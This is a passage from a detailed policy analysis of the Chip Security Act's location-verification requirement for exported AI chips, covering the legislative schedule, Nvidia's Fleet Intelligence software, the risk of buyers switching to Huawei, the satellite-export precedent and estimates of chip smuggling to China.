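Rehman worries about the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can hide the evidence. The concern is reasonable given the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case. But Commerce could fix this in its rule by making inspections random, which the wording allows.

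Commerce may also vary the mechanism by region and by company, according to the risk of diversion. For example, it could require signal checks in Malaysia and accept written assurances from an American company in Britain. This staging is useful but limited, because Huizenga's amendment would require some mechanism for covered exports to every foreign country by the same one-year deadline, so Commerce could not start with one region and wait for a review before adding the others.

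The requirement applies only to AI chips for data centres and excludes ordinary CPUs, network switches and chips inside the United States. A company that only manufactures chips to other firms' designs, as TSMC does, has no duties as a manufacturer. The requirement takes effect when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it does not apply to most chips already installed until their owners sell or move them. The amendment still lets Commerce verify the location and owner of any covered chip already abroad and keep a register of these chips. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory, and it would give inspectors the inventory they now lack.

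The amendment is milder than the original bill in its treatment of controls that stop chips from working. The May 2025 text required Commerce to study workload verification and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The June text drops both and adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This provision is weaker than a ban, though people usually call it one. Read literally, it means only that the Act does not order such measures, and another clause preserves Commerce's powers under other export laws.

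From the second year, Commerce would have to study possible improvements and report to Congress. The reports must cover reliability, effects on performance, new security weaknesses, vulnerability to tampering and the expected cost of defeating each method at scale. A good attack test would produce similar information. But the first report is due a year after the requirement takes effect, and the assessment before the rule does not have to include any attack testing, so Congress would require the control before learning what it costs to defeat.

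### What reached the defence bill

The Act then entered the negotiations over the defence bill. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reports that the House passed its version in July, mainly along party lines, while the Senate's version stalled. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, cites unnamed sources who expected the Act to be in the package of changes that the Senate bill's managers were preparing.

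Pressure for stricter rules grew in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to Jensen Huang's admission of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. It has denied wrongdoing.

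On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve the Act's inclusion. Eastland's sources said that it had undergone "minimal changes", but did not say which version they were comparing it with. Her summary describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the alternatives to signal checks have probably survived. Congressional leaders had not released the final text as of 4 December, so people outside the negotiations did not yet know what had happened to the initial assessment, the one-year deadline, the reporting duty and the language on kill switches.

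### Whether the schedule leaves time for a pilot

If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, its deadlines would fall on these dates:

| Time after enactment | Date | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on its assessment and the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Publish a proposed rule |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and impose the requirement |
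| Two years | 31 December 2028 | Report on improvements and the cost of defeating them, then again each year through 2031 |

A serious pilot might need three months to choose sites and reach agreements with owners, six months to take measurements, and a month to resolve the last alarms and analyse the results. If preparations started on the day of enactment, the pilot would finish about 300 days later, three months after the report to Congress and one month after the proposed rule. The results could still change the final rule, but the public would have been commenting on the proposal without seeing them.

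If BIS prepares before enactment, measurements could begin on the first day and, with a month of analysis, finish almost exactly when the report is due. BIS already attaches conditions to export licences, so it can start recruiting a random sample of buyers before the Act passes. The original 180-day deadline would have been too short for a six-month pilot even if everything had been ready on the first day.

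Neither the May 2025 bill nor the June 2026 amendment requires a pilot, nor do the clauses Rehman quotes from the committee text. The assessment in the June amendment must recommend mechanisms that would detect diversion effectively and be technically feasible and cost-effective. Commerce could consult companies and experts and conclude that a mechanism meets these criteria, without moving any chips to test it.

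The amendment still lets evidence affect the outcome, because Commerce must impose the requirement only as far as it fits the assessment's recommendations. If a pilot showed that signal timing gave the wrong location for too many lawful chips in Indonesia, Commerce could recommend inspections there instead. It could also make that change after the final rule, since inspections satisfy the law too. This flexibility matters because a high false alarm rate would not justify the amendment's only waiver, which depends on competition from foreign chips.

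The wording requires Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A technique that a company developed six months after enactment might have to wait for the later round of improvements, even if it passed every test. A pilot could still confirm or reject techniques that existed at enactment.

Commerce could require improvements only within two years of the first report on them. That is ample time for software. A circuit could take up to three years to reach the market under the two-year product cycle in the example above, so Commerce would have to set a compliance date that falls after its own two-year deadline. The amendment does not make clear that it could.

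Rehman makes the opposite objection, that the schedule is dangerously slow. The first requirement would come in December 2027, and improvements might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. She points out that the deadlines are upper limits and wants Commerce to act sooner. Commerce could do so safely with inspections, but less safely with signal checks that no pilot has tested.

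### The exemption from ordinary rulemaking

Most American regulators must follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 when they write rules. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Companies can then ask a court to strike down the final rule, for instance because the agency ignored evidence.

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from standard rulemaking procedures and removes the usual grounds for challenging them in court. BIS can therefore issue a rule without warning, which makes sense when a public proposal would give smugglers months to stock up. Huizenga's amendment extends the exemption to the chip requirement.

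The amendment restores some of the consultation. Commerce must publish a proposed rule and ask for comments on who must comply, how they should share information and how to apply the rule in countries with strict data laws. It must also consult chip companies, security specialists and researchers during the initial assessment. But the amendment does not restore the ordinary right to challenge the rule in court. If a pilot found a 3% false alarm rate and Commerce imposed the check anyway, a cloud company could complain to Congress, but it probably could not get a judge to overturn the rule for lack of evidence. A constitutional challenge might still be possible.

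Congress would therefore be the main outside check on the quality of the evidence. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of Nvidia and chip exports. The assessment report must be unclassified, although Commerce may put sensitive findings in a classified annex. The amendment also carries over section 1761(h) of the 2018 law, which keeps much of the information that BIS collects from companies confidential. Error rates from a pilot could easily be kept confidential under that section unless Commerce chose to publish them, so Congress should ask for them specifically.

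The exemption also helps with staged introduction, because a regulator that can impose a rule quickly can usually correct it quickly too. If false alarms suddenly rose in Thailand, BIS could switch chip owners there to inspections within days, while an agency under the ordinary procedure might need months to amend its rule.

### What the official cost estimate covers

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, examined the committee version in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). CBO expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. The new staff would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress.

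The estimate does not mention a pilot, and ten people could do little investigating on top of that work. If a check on a million chips raised 5,000 false alarms a year, and companies had to report every one, each employee would receive about two per working day. At the higher IAPS estimate, running the landmark servers for one year would cost more than the whole CBO figure for BIS, though the companies would presumably pay for them.

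CBO also concluded that the bill would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold in a federal law on unfunded mandates. But its estimate leaves out most of what companies would spend. BIS has no obligation to grant an export licence, so CBO does not count the conditions of a licence as a mandate. It counted only what companies that do not need a licence would spend on supplying information. A pilot should measure the costs of the software, the staff who answer alarms and any lost computing time, which the estimate mostly excludes.

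### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has meanwhile extended a control of its own in stages, by contract. Its data-centre management software, Fleet Intelligence, can also report where chips are. Nvidia began offering it as an option in December 2025. The news site Infobae describes the location feature as a delay-based check that estimates which country a chip is in.

In early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol if they wanted to join its partner programme. Membership brings a public endorsement and preferential access to scarce chips. The software remained voluntary for everyone else. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that by default owners did not have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government.

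On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are specialised companies that rent out computing power on Nvidia chips. By Nvidia's count, the software already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Infobae reports that Nvidia had not given a start date, said which chip generations must use the software or explained what would happen to a company that refused.

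Nvidia proceeded in a sensible order, starting with volunteers, then moving to a region that officials associate with smuggling, and then announcing a worldwide condition. But the worldwide condition came less than four weeks after the regional one, and Nvidia published no results in between. Political pressure seems to explain the timing better than anything the software had found. The condition was also a sharp change of position for Nvidia, which had previously argued, with other companies in an industry group, that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible.

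The 100,000 chips partly meet that objection, because they are good evidence that Nvidia can install the software on many machines in working data centres and that at least some operators will accept it. A requirement based on similar software would not have to start from a laboratory prototype. The figure is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because Nvidia has not published how many sites the chips are in. It also does not show how many owners use the location feature.

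No known published results show how many diverted chips Fleet Intelligence has detected or missed, or how many lawful chips it has placed in the wrong country. No results from attack tests are public either. The condition may also fail to cover the companies most likely to divert chips, because a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never rents out computing power is not a neocloud.

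Even the software's role in government inspections is uncertain. According to Infobae, customers would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes it as a way for Nvidia to verify the chips' identity and location during those audits. If customers supply the evidence, a dishonest one could try to alter it.

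Nvidia also promises physical checks after delivery, but its record shows why someone else should verify the results. Huang said that Nvidia had examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every chip. In December 2025 the company promised to return to Megaspeed's data centres. In November 2026, according to Infobae, it declined to say whether it had carried out any new inspections.

BIS could use Fleet Intelligence to shorten its own pilot. The software is already running, so most of the three months of preparation would go into choosing sites and agreeing on access to the data. An independent auditor could then run seeded tests on the software and publish the results.

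## How a requirement can move buyers to other suppliers

A pilot can show how well a location check works on the chips that carry it, but a data centre operator in Johor or Abu Dhabi may respond to the check by buying chips without one. Market substitution happens when lawful buyers switch to chips that a control does not cover. The risk of it is the main economic argument against an early requirement, and it depends on a chain of five steps.

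| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The requirement raises buyers' costs or lowers their trust | Bills, lost computing time, and tenders or contracts in which buyers object to the control |
| A rival chip is good enough and available | Tests on the buyers' own programs, with firm prices and delivery dates |
| Buyers switch | Orders, compared with those of similar buyers who do not face the requirement |
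| The rival gains revenue and scale | Sales and output beyond what the rival would have had anyway |
| The control covers less of the market | The share of AI chips in use abroad that the control reaches |

The direct cost of a location check is too small to move buyers to other suppliers. Even the highest estimate for the landmark servers, $12.50 per chip a year, plus $10 for investigating false alarms, is less than 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Compliance doesn't seem to worry Nvidia's engineers much either. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do what the bill asks. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

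Distrust is a more plausible cause. A buyer will own the chips for years, so it has to consider the next law as well as this one. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before it connects. A buyer might refuse a harmless location check because it expects a switch-off to follow. Promises in the current bill would not entirely remove that fear, since a later Congress can change them.

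Buyers can also switch only if another supplier meets their needs. The requirement would apply to AMD's data-centre chips as well as Nvidia's, so moving between American suppliers would not avoid it. The realistic alternatives are mostly Chinese, above all Huawei's Ascend chips. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 40% of lawful buyers dislike the check enough to consider leaving, a Chinese chip would do the job for a quarter of those, and half of that group could get enough chips. Then 5% of buyers would switch, so strong complaints about a control can lead to few lost sales.

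### How many buyers a control can afford to lose

Whether 5% is too many depends on how much diversion the control prevents. Suppose a company sells 100 chips. Without the control, smugglers divert 5 of them, and with it they divert 1. The control prevents 4 diversions, and its supporters have to weigh that against the lawful sales it loses from the other 95:

break-even share of lawful buyers = diversions prevented × relative harm ÷ lawful sales

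Relative harm is the harm from one diverted chip divided by the harm from one lawful sale lost to a rival. If relative harm is 5, the requirement's gain disappears once about 21% of the lawful buyers switch suppliers (4 × 5 ÷ 95). If the two harms are equal, the gain disappears at about 4%.

The result also depends heavily on how common diversion is. This table's last column assumes that smugglers divert 5 chips in 1,000, close to the rate that Nvidia's spokesperson gave, and that the control still prevents four fifths of that diversion.

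| Relative harm of a diverted chip | Break-even share if 5 in 100 are diverted | Break-even share if 5 in 1,000 are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 21% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 42% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 84% | 8.0% |

The rarer someone thinks smuggling is, the more they should worry about losing buyers. If smugglers take 1 chip in 1,000, and a smuggled chip does five times as much harm as a lost sale, a control that prevents four fifths of smuggling breaks even when 0.4% of lawful buyers leave. The same arithmetic favours concentrating strict checks in regions where smuggling is more likely.

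Nobody has measured whether losing a sale to a rival does more harm than having a chip smuggled, and the balance will change over time. While chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little when a buyer leaves because it can sell the chip to the next customer, and the rival gains only if it has a chip to spare. A lost sale does more damage once supply catches up. The harm can also last longer than that of a smuggled chip, which wears out in a few years, because a buyer who has rewritten its software for another chip may not come back. Trying a control during the present shortage would therefore do relatively little harm, though a manufacturer that loses no customers during a shortage could still lose them later.

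### The dispute over the H20

China's government is the only one so far to have publicly treated proposed American location checks as a reason to distrust American chips. Nvidia developed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with US export limits. Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC because its existing stock would not meet the strong demand.

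Meanwhile, American interest in tracking chips was growing. Transformer reports that in July, two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said it acted because American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions, and because American experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were mature. The fuller translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) shows that the regulator required Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20.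 Neither account mentions any test that had found a vulnerability or backdoor in an H20.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. It then published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington as much as at Beijing. Nvidia argued that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers and "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and it cited the failure of the Clipper chip as a warning.

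The denial does not conflict with the claim that Nvidia's chips can support a location check, because a delay-based check neither controls the chip nor works without the owner's knowledge. Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls and objected to permanent switches in the hardware. But in November 2026 it announced a condition that makes Fleet Intelligence compulsory for specialised cloud companies abroad, which is harder to reconcile with that distinction. The software may still be harmless, but a customer who must run it to buy chips no longer has much control over it.

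Beijing also discouraged purchases. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025) cites unnamed people who said the authorities had sent notices to various companies over the previous few weeks. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. Some of the notices may have gone out before the summons, so the public dispute over backdoors may not have caused them.

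### Chip controls, export bans and Chinese policy

Nvidia's business in China has since become very small. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped those shipments.

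At least three things could explain this decline. One is the American export ban, which keeps Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China, so Chinese companies that want comparable chips have to smuggle them, rent them abroad or settle for domestic ones. Another is Beijing's policy of replacing foreign technology, which gives buyers a reason to avoid even the American chips they can legally buy. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and self-reliance. The third is distrust of location checks and remote shutdown.

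The third explanation has the least evidence. No American law required a location check on the H20, and Congress had not advanced the bill when the regulator summoned Nvidia. The export ban dates from 2022, and China had been trying to replace foreign chips since long before that. Beijing would probably have discouraged H20 purchases even without the tracking proposals, though they gave it a convenient public reason and may have made its guidance stricter. More than a year after the accusation, Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion worth of Nvidia chips in a single quarter, so distrust did not keep them away when American chips were available and good domestic ones were scarce.

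Chip makers also have few sales left to lose in China because of a location requirement, since other rules already exclude buyers there. Nvidia assumes no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. Eastland reports that the defence bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Whether Huawei could supply the buyers who leave

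The more useful Chinese evidence is about supply, because a buyer in Malaysia can switch to Huawei only if Huawei has chips to sell. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the article gives no sales figures. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese suppliers to meet nearly all domestic demand.

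Huawei also wants customers abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, the company has brought forward its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter, talks of offering "the world a new option", and is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. But it cannot meet demand at home. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components, and DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Xu therefore said that Huawei had no plans for large-scale exports, although some countries with urgent needs might get limited quantities.

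High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to move data faster, is one of the bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume, and the United States bars the three leading foreign suppliers from selling it to China. Huawei designs its own but does not say who makes it. If a Chinese supplier began volume production, Huawei could export many more chips, so that would be an important early warning that buyers could switch to Huawei.

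Whether an Ascend chip is good enough depends on the work. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese AI developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their models, but use more domestic hardware to run them. Buyers who mainly run models would therefore find it easier to switch than those who train them. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the company has deployed more than 1,000 clusters of an earlier model. Clusters of weaker chips tend to use more electricity for the same work, which matters less in the Gulf, where energy is cheap, than in Singapore. Huawei must also compete with newer Nvidia designs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, notes Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance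 per megawatt.

Foreign buyers also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A cloud company that depends on American banks, software or customers would need a strong reason to take that risk.

Huawei would benefit from the revenue of buyers who switch, but it will have a large market without them. Morgan Stanley, quoted in The Straits Times, estimates that Chinese demand for computing power could reach 646 billion yuan (roughly $96 billion) by 2030. If Huawei is already selling everything it can make, a new customer in Egypt mostly displaces one in China and adds little to Huawei's scale. That would change when Huawei has spare manufacturing capacity.

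### Buyers in the Gulf, South-East Asia and Europe

These buyers matter most to the argument because they can lawfully buy the best American chips and would have to accept the check. Almost no public evidence shows how they would respond. Operators who already use Fleet Intelligence have accepted monitoring software, but many joined when it was optional, so they are probably the buyers least likely to object.

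Investors seemed relaxed about the compulsory version. Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, reports that shares in Nebius and IREN, a Dutch and an Australian cloud company that the condition might affect, rose about 9% after Nvidia announced it. This is weak evidence that the condition is harmless, because Nvidia reaffirmed in the same announcement that it would give priority to the United States and its allies, and investors could have been responding to that. Shareholders were also judging the companies' prospects rather than deciding which chips to buy.

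Orders placed in 2027 will be better evidence, but they will be hard to interpret because BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, days before Nvidia's announcement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for Brazil, four South-East Asian countries and the United Arab Emirates, with an exception to the UAE requirement for certain preapproved entities. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to Chinese companies. If a Malaysian cloud company buys Ascend chips in 2027, it may be avoiding the licence, trying to keep its Chinese customers, or objecting to Fleet Intelligence.

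Comparing countries could separate some of these effects. Most European buyers would face the location requirement but not the new country-based licences, while Malaysian buyers would face both. Suppose the American share of new AI chips falls by 3 percentage points in Europe and 10 in Malaysia. The location requirement might then account for about 3 of the 10 points in Malaysia, and the licences for much of the rest. The estimate would be rough, because Huawei may also be marketing more aggressively in Malaysia, and Europeans may trust the US government more or less than Malaysians do.

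BIS could get cleaner evidence from a pilot that attaches the check to a random sample of export licences. It would count how many buyers withdraw with and without the check, then find out what they buy instead, since a buyer who withdraws may have been a smuggler. The number of buyers limits how small an effect the pilot can detect. If 5% of ordinary applicants withdraw anyway, BIS would need about 45 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an extra 21 percentage points, and about 630 in each group to detect an extra 4 points. So a pilot could probably detect the 21-point loss that matters if a diverted chip does five times the harm, but not the 4-point loss that matters if the harms are equal.

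Counting buyers could also mislead in the Gulf, where a few very large projects account for much of the demand. One state-backed developer that chose Huawei could matter more than 50 small companies that stayed with their current suppliers. Interviews and tender documents would be more informative there than the percentage of buyers who switch. They could show whether buyers ask for chips without location reporting or have tested an alternative, and what price or delay would make them choose it.

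### American satellites after 1999

The closest historical comparison is probably American control of satellite exports. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. American engineers helped to investigate the failure. Congress feared that their advice had also improved Chinese missiles, so it moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's list of controlled military goods. From March 1999 manufacturers needed a munitions licence to export these satellites, their parts or technical information about them.

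The rules still applied to American parts after they were built into foreign products. If a European satellite contained even one listed American component, its maker needed the US government's permission to export it, and the government would not let it go to China for launch. Foreign manufacturers therefore had a reason to remove American parts. The European company that became Thales Alenia Space sold satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained nothing covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Its customers could use cheaper Chinese rockets, and several did from 2005.

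American manufacturers lost market share over the same period. According to one commonly quoted industry estimate, their share of commercial satellites fell from 83% before the change to about 50% by the mid-2000s, a loss of about 40% of the original share. Their share of revenue fell from a little over 60% to a little over 40%, a loss of about a third. If the licensing rules caused all of these losses, both are well above the thresholds in the break-even example.

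The licensing rules were probably not the only reason American satellite manufacturers lost market share. Telecommunications companies cut their spending after the stock market crash of 2000, European governments supported their own manufacturers, exchange rates moved, and faults in one important American model put off customers. There were also only about 20 large commercial orders a year, so one contract could change a country's share by 5 percentage points. American manufacturers blamed the rules, but they also wanted Congress to relax them. The ITAR-free satellites, built without parts covered by American arms export rules, are better evidence of a causal link, because a company changed its product to escape an American rule and found buyers for it.

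Even the satellite evidence is mixed. Thales Alenia Space gave up its ITAR-free satellite line in 2013, after the State Department found that some of the satellites contained controlled American parts. The company said its American suppliers had misclassified them. Congress had already passed a law in January 2013 that let the president move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list, and the change took effect in November 2014. The ban on exports to China remained. Correcting the policy took more than 15 years, and European manufacturers became well established in that time.

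The satellite comparison is more worrying for AI chip licences than for location checks. Satellite buyers faced delays before the sale and uncertainty about whether they could buy at all. The November 2026 licensing rule creates similar problems, while a location check mostly operates after delivery. Satellite buyers could also turn to experienced European manufacturers in 1999, whereas chip buyers who turn to Huawei would find a weaker product and a waiting list at home. But the pace of the satellite reform is relevant to both licences and location checks, because a government may take a decade to repeal a compulsory control after customers have started to leave.

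### Whether location checks could increase exports

Supporters can argue that a reliable hardware control would increase lawful sales. BIS may refuse a licence because it cannot know where the chips will go after delivery. If a reliable check showed where they went, BIS could approve buyers it now turns away.

Suppose, in the break-even example, that the check lets BIS approve 10 more chips and smugglers divert 1 of them. The 9 extra lawful sales offset 9 lost ones, but at a relative harm of 5, the diverted chip does as much harm as 5 lost sales, so the net gain is worth 4 sales. About 25% of the original lawful buyers can then leave before the benefit disappears, up from 21%. If smugglers diverted only 1 in 100 of the extra chips, the figure would be about 31%. The argument is therefore strongest if the check also works well on the risky buyers whom BIS used to refuse.

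Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to include in its first report to Congress any recommendations for more flexible rules on which countries may receive chips that carry a security mechanism. Later reports would have to include any such recommendations for chips with improved mechanisms. Commerce would not have to recommend anything or act on its recommendations.

Recent policy has gone the other way. The November rule abolished an authorisation that let vetted data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each export. The exceptions that Holland & Knight describes for South-East Asia and the Emirates depend on who the parties are, with no mention of location checks. Nvidia did not obtain easier licences in return for making Fleet Intelligence compulsory, and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the company will support further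 limits on the types and quantities of chips it can export.

BIS could test the claim that checks expand exports by offering faster decisions to buyers who accept the check. If approvals rose and inspections found no increase in diversion, the check would be helping American exporters. The offer would also reduce the risk of buyers switching to other suppliers, because they would get something in return for accepting the control. Without such an offer, the claim rests on an untested assumption about how BIS will behave.

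### The competitiveness waiver

The June amendment contains a safeguard against lost sales. Every year Commerce would have to assess how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. The department could also waive any of the Act's requirements, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, if it found all of the following:

- the security mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
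- they are inconsistent with US national security interests;
- Commerce's other export-control powers have not adequately dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that fall outside the requirement.

Commerce would have to give Congress a written notice containing "detailed quantitative analysis" at least 30 days before using the waiver. On 4 December, it was unclear whether the unreleased final text still included the waiver.

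Commerce would need to show both that the security mechanism had caused American sales to fall and that foreign chips were available in quantity. The second condition will be very hard to satisfy if Huawei still cannot meet demand at home, which seems right while buyers have few alternatives. The amendment does not say what volume is "sufficient" or what share of lost sales is an "undue burden". It also does not separately require Commerce to publish the annual assessment.

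Sales figures could also arrive too late. Large buyers choose their hardware long before a data centre opens, and by the time market share changes, their software may already be adapted to the rival chip. Commerce should also collect earlier evidence: exports of Ascend chips by country, their prices and delivery times, Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory, and tenders in which a buyer rejected an American chip because of the check. Confidential interviews after lost tenders would help distinguish objections to the check from objections to the licence.

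Commerce could use the break-even calculation to set thresholds for reviewing or waiving the requirement. Suppose it decided in advance that one diverted chip does five times the harm of one lost sale, and that the control cuts diversion from 5% to 1%. It might begin a formal review when 4% of lawful sales had moved to foreign chips because of the control, and consider a waiver at 21%. If the true diversion rate were 0.5%, the waiver threshold would fall to 2%, so Commerce can't set it sensibly until inspections provide a better estimate of diversion.

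Commerce's analysis for Congress in 2029 would also need a baseline of what buyers order without the requirement. If the Act passes in December 2026, the requirement is due a year later, so Commerce would have 2027 to record those orders. By then, the November licensing rule will already have distorted orders from South-East Asia and the Emirates, and Nvidia's own condition may affect cloud companies everywhere outside the United States. Commerce would have to record which buyers face each of these rules, or its analysis could attribute lost sales to the location check when the licensing rule caused them.

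## How restricted users can get computing power without defeating the control

Lawful buyers who dislike a control can switch to another supplier. Restricted users, such as the Chinese AI developers whom American export rules bar from buying the best chips, can look for another way to get the same computing power, which is called displacement. Even if a location check worked perfectly on every chip it covered, those developers could still have as much computing power as before.

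Suppose restricted users have 100 units of computing power: 40 from smuggled chips, 30 rented abroad and 30 from chips they bought lawfully. A new check cuts the smuggled part from 40 units to 10. If they then rent 20 more units and lawfully buy 5 more, they still have 95 units.

net reduction = reduction on the closed route × (1 − displacement rate)

The displacement rate is the share of lost computing power that users replace by other means, here 25 ÷ 30, or 83%. The check removed three quarters of the smuggled computing power but lowered the total by only 5%. The check may still be worthwhile, because the replacement can cost more or arrive later. A company that rents chips abroad can also lose access overnight, while one that has smuggled chips can keep using them.

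### Chips that a location check would not reach

Huizenga's amendment of June 2026 would not affect chips already in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025. A chip that arrived in 2025 and lasts four years will work until 2029, more than a year after the requirement would probably begin.

If smugglers divert chips before anyone switches them on, a location check would also miss them until the owner fails to register them by a deadline. The losses therefore depend on how long owners have to register. If a front company receives 2,000 chips a month and has 30 days to register them, about 2,000 chips could be gone before the first deadline passes. With 90 days, it would be about 6,000. Officials can then deny the company more chips, but its owners may already have set up another one.

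Restricted users can also get computing power without smuggling, because manufacturers can design chips that fall just under an export threshold and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

### How many chips smugglers divert

CNAS (October 2023) predicted that smugglers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Its widely quoted later estimate for 2024, about 140,000 chips, comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist.

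Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 chips is the median result of simulations, not a count. They repeatedly drew random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, within limits based on reported cases where possible. Besides shell companies, the simulations also covered smugglers who set up real cloud companies, buy large quantities directly from server makers or chip makers, and send some of the chips on to China. The paper gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, while Epoch AI reports the 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000.

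The authors also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can advertise chips they do not have. The median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

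Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power had been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips that indictments and journalists alleged had been diverted or gone missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counted as individual chips rather than H100-equivalents, the estimates are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025.

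The Super Micro indictment and press reports about Megaspeed account for about 252,000, or 89%, of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged cases used in the first calculation. The calculation also relies on a guess that authorities and reporters have detected about a quarter of all diversion. Epoch AI based this guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives its range as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another. If the proven cases eventually came to 150,000 H100-equivalents, the estimated total diversion would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate and 250,000 at a 60% rate.

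The similar smuggling estimates from CNAS and Epoch AI don't independently confirm each other, because Epoch AI's model of sellers borrows from the CNAS model. A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, starts from the CNAS figure, and all three draw on much the same reporting. Large-scale smuggling is very likely, but the evidence for any particular number is weak.

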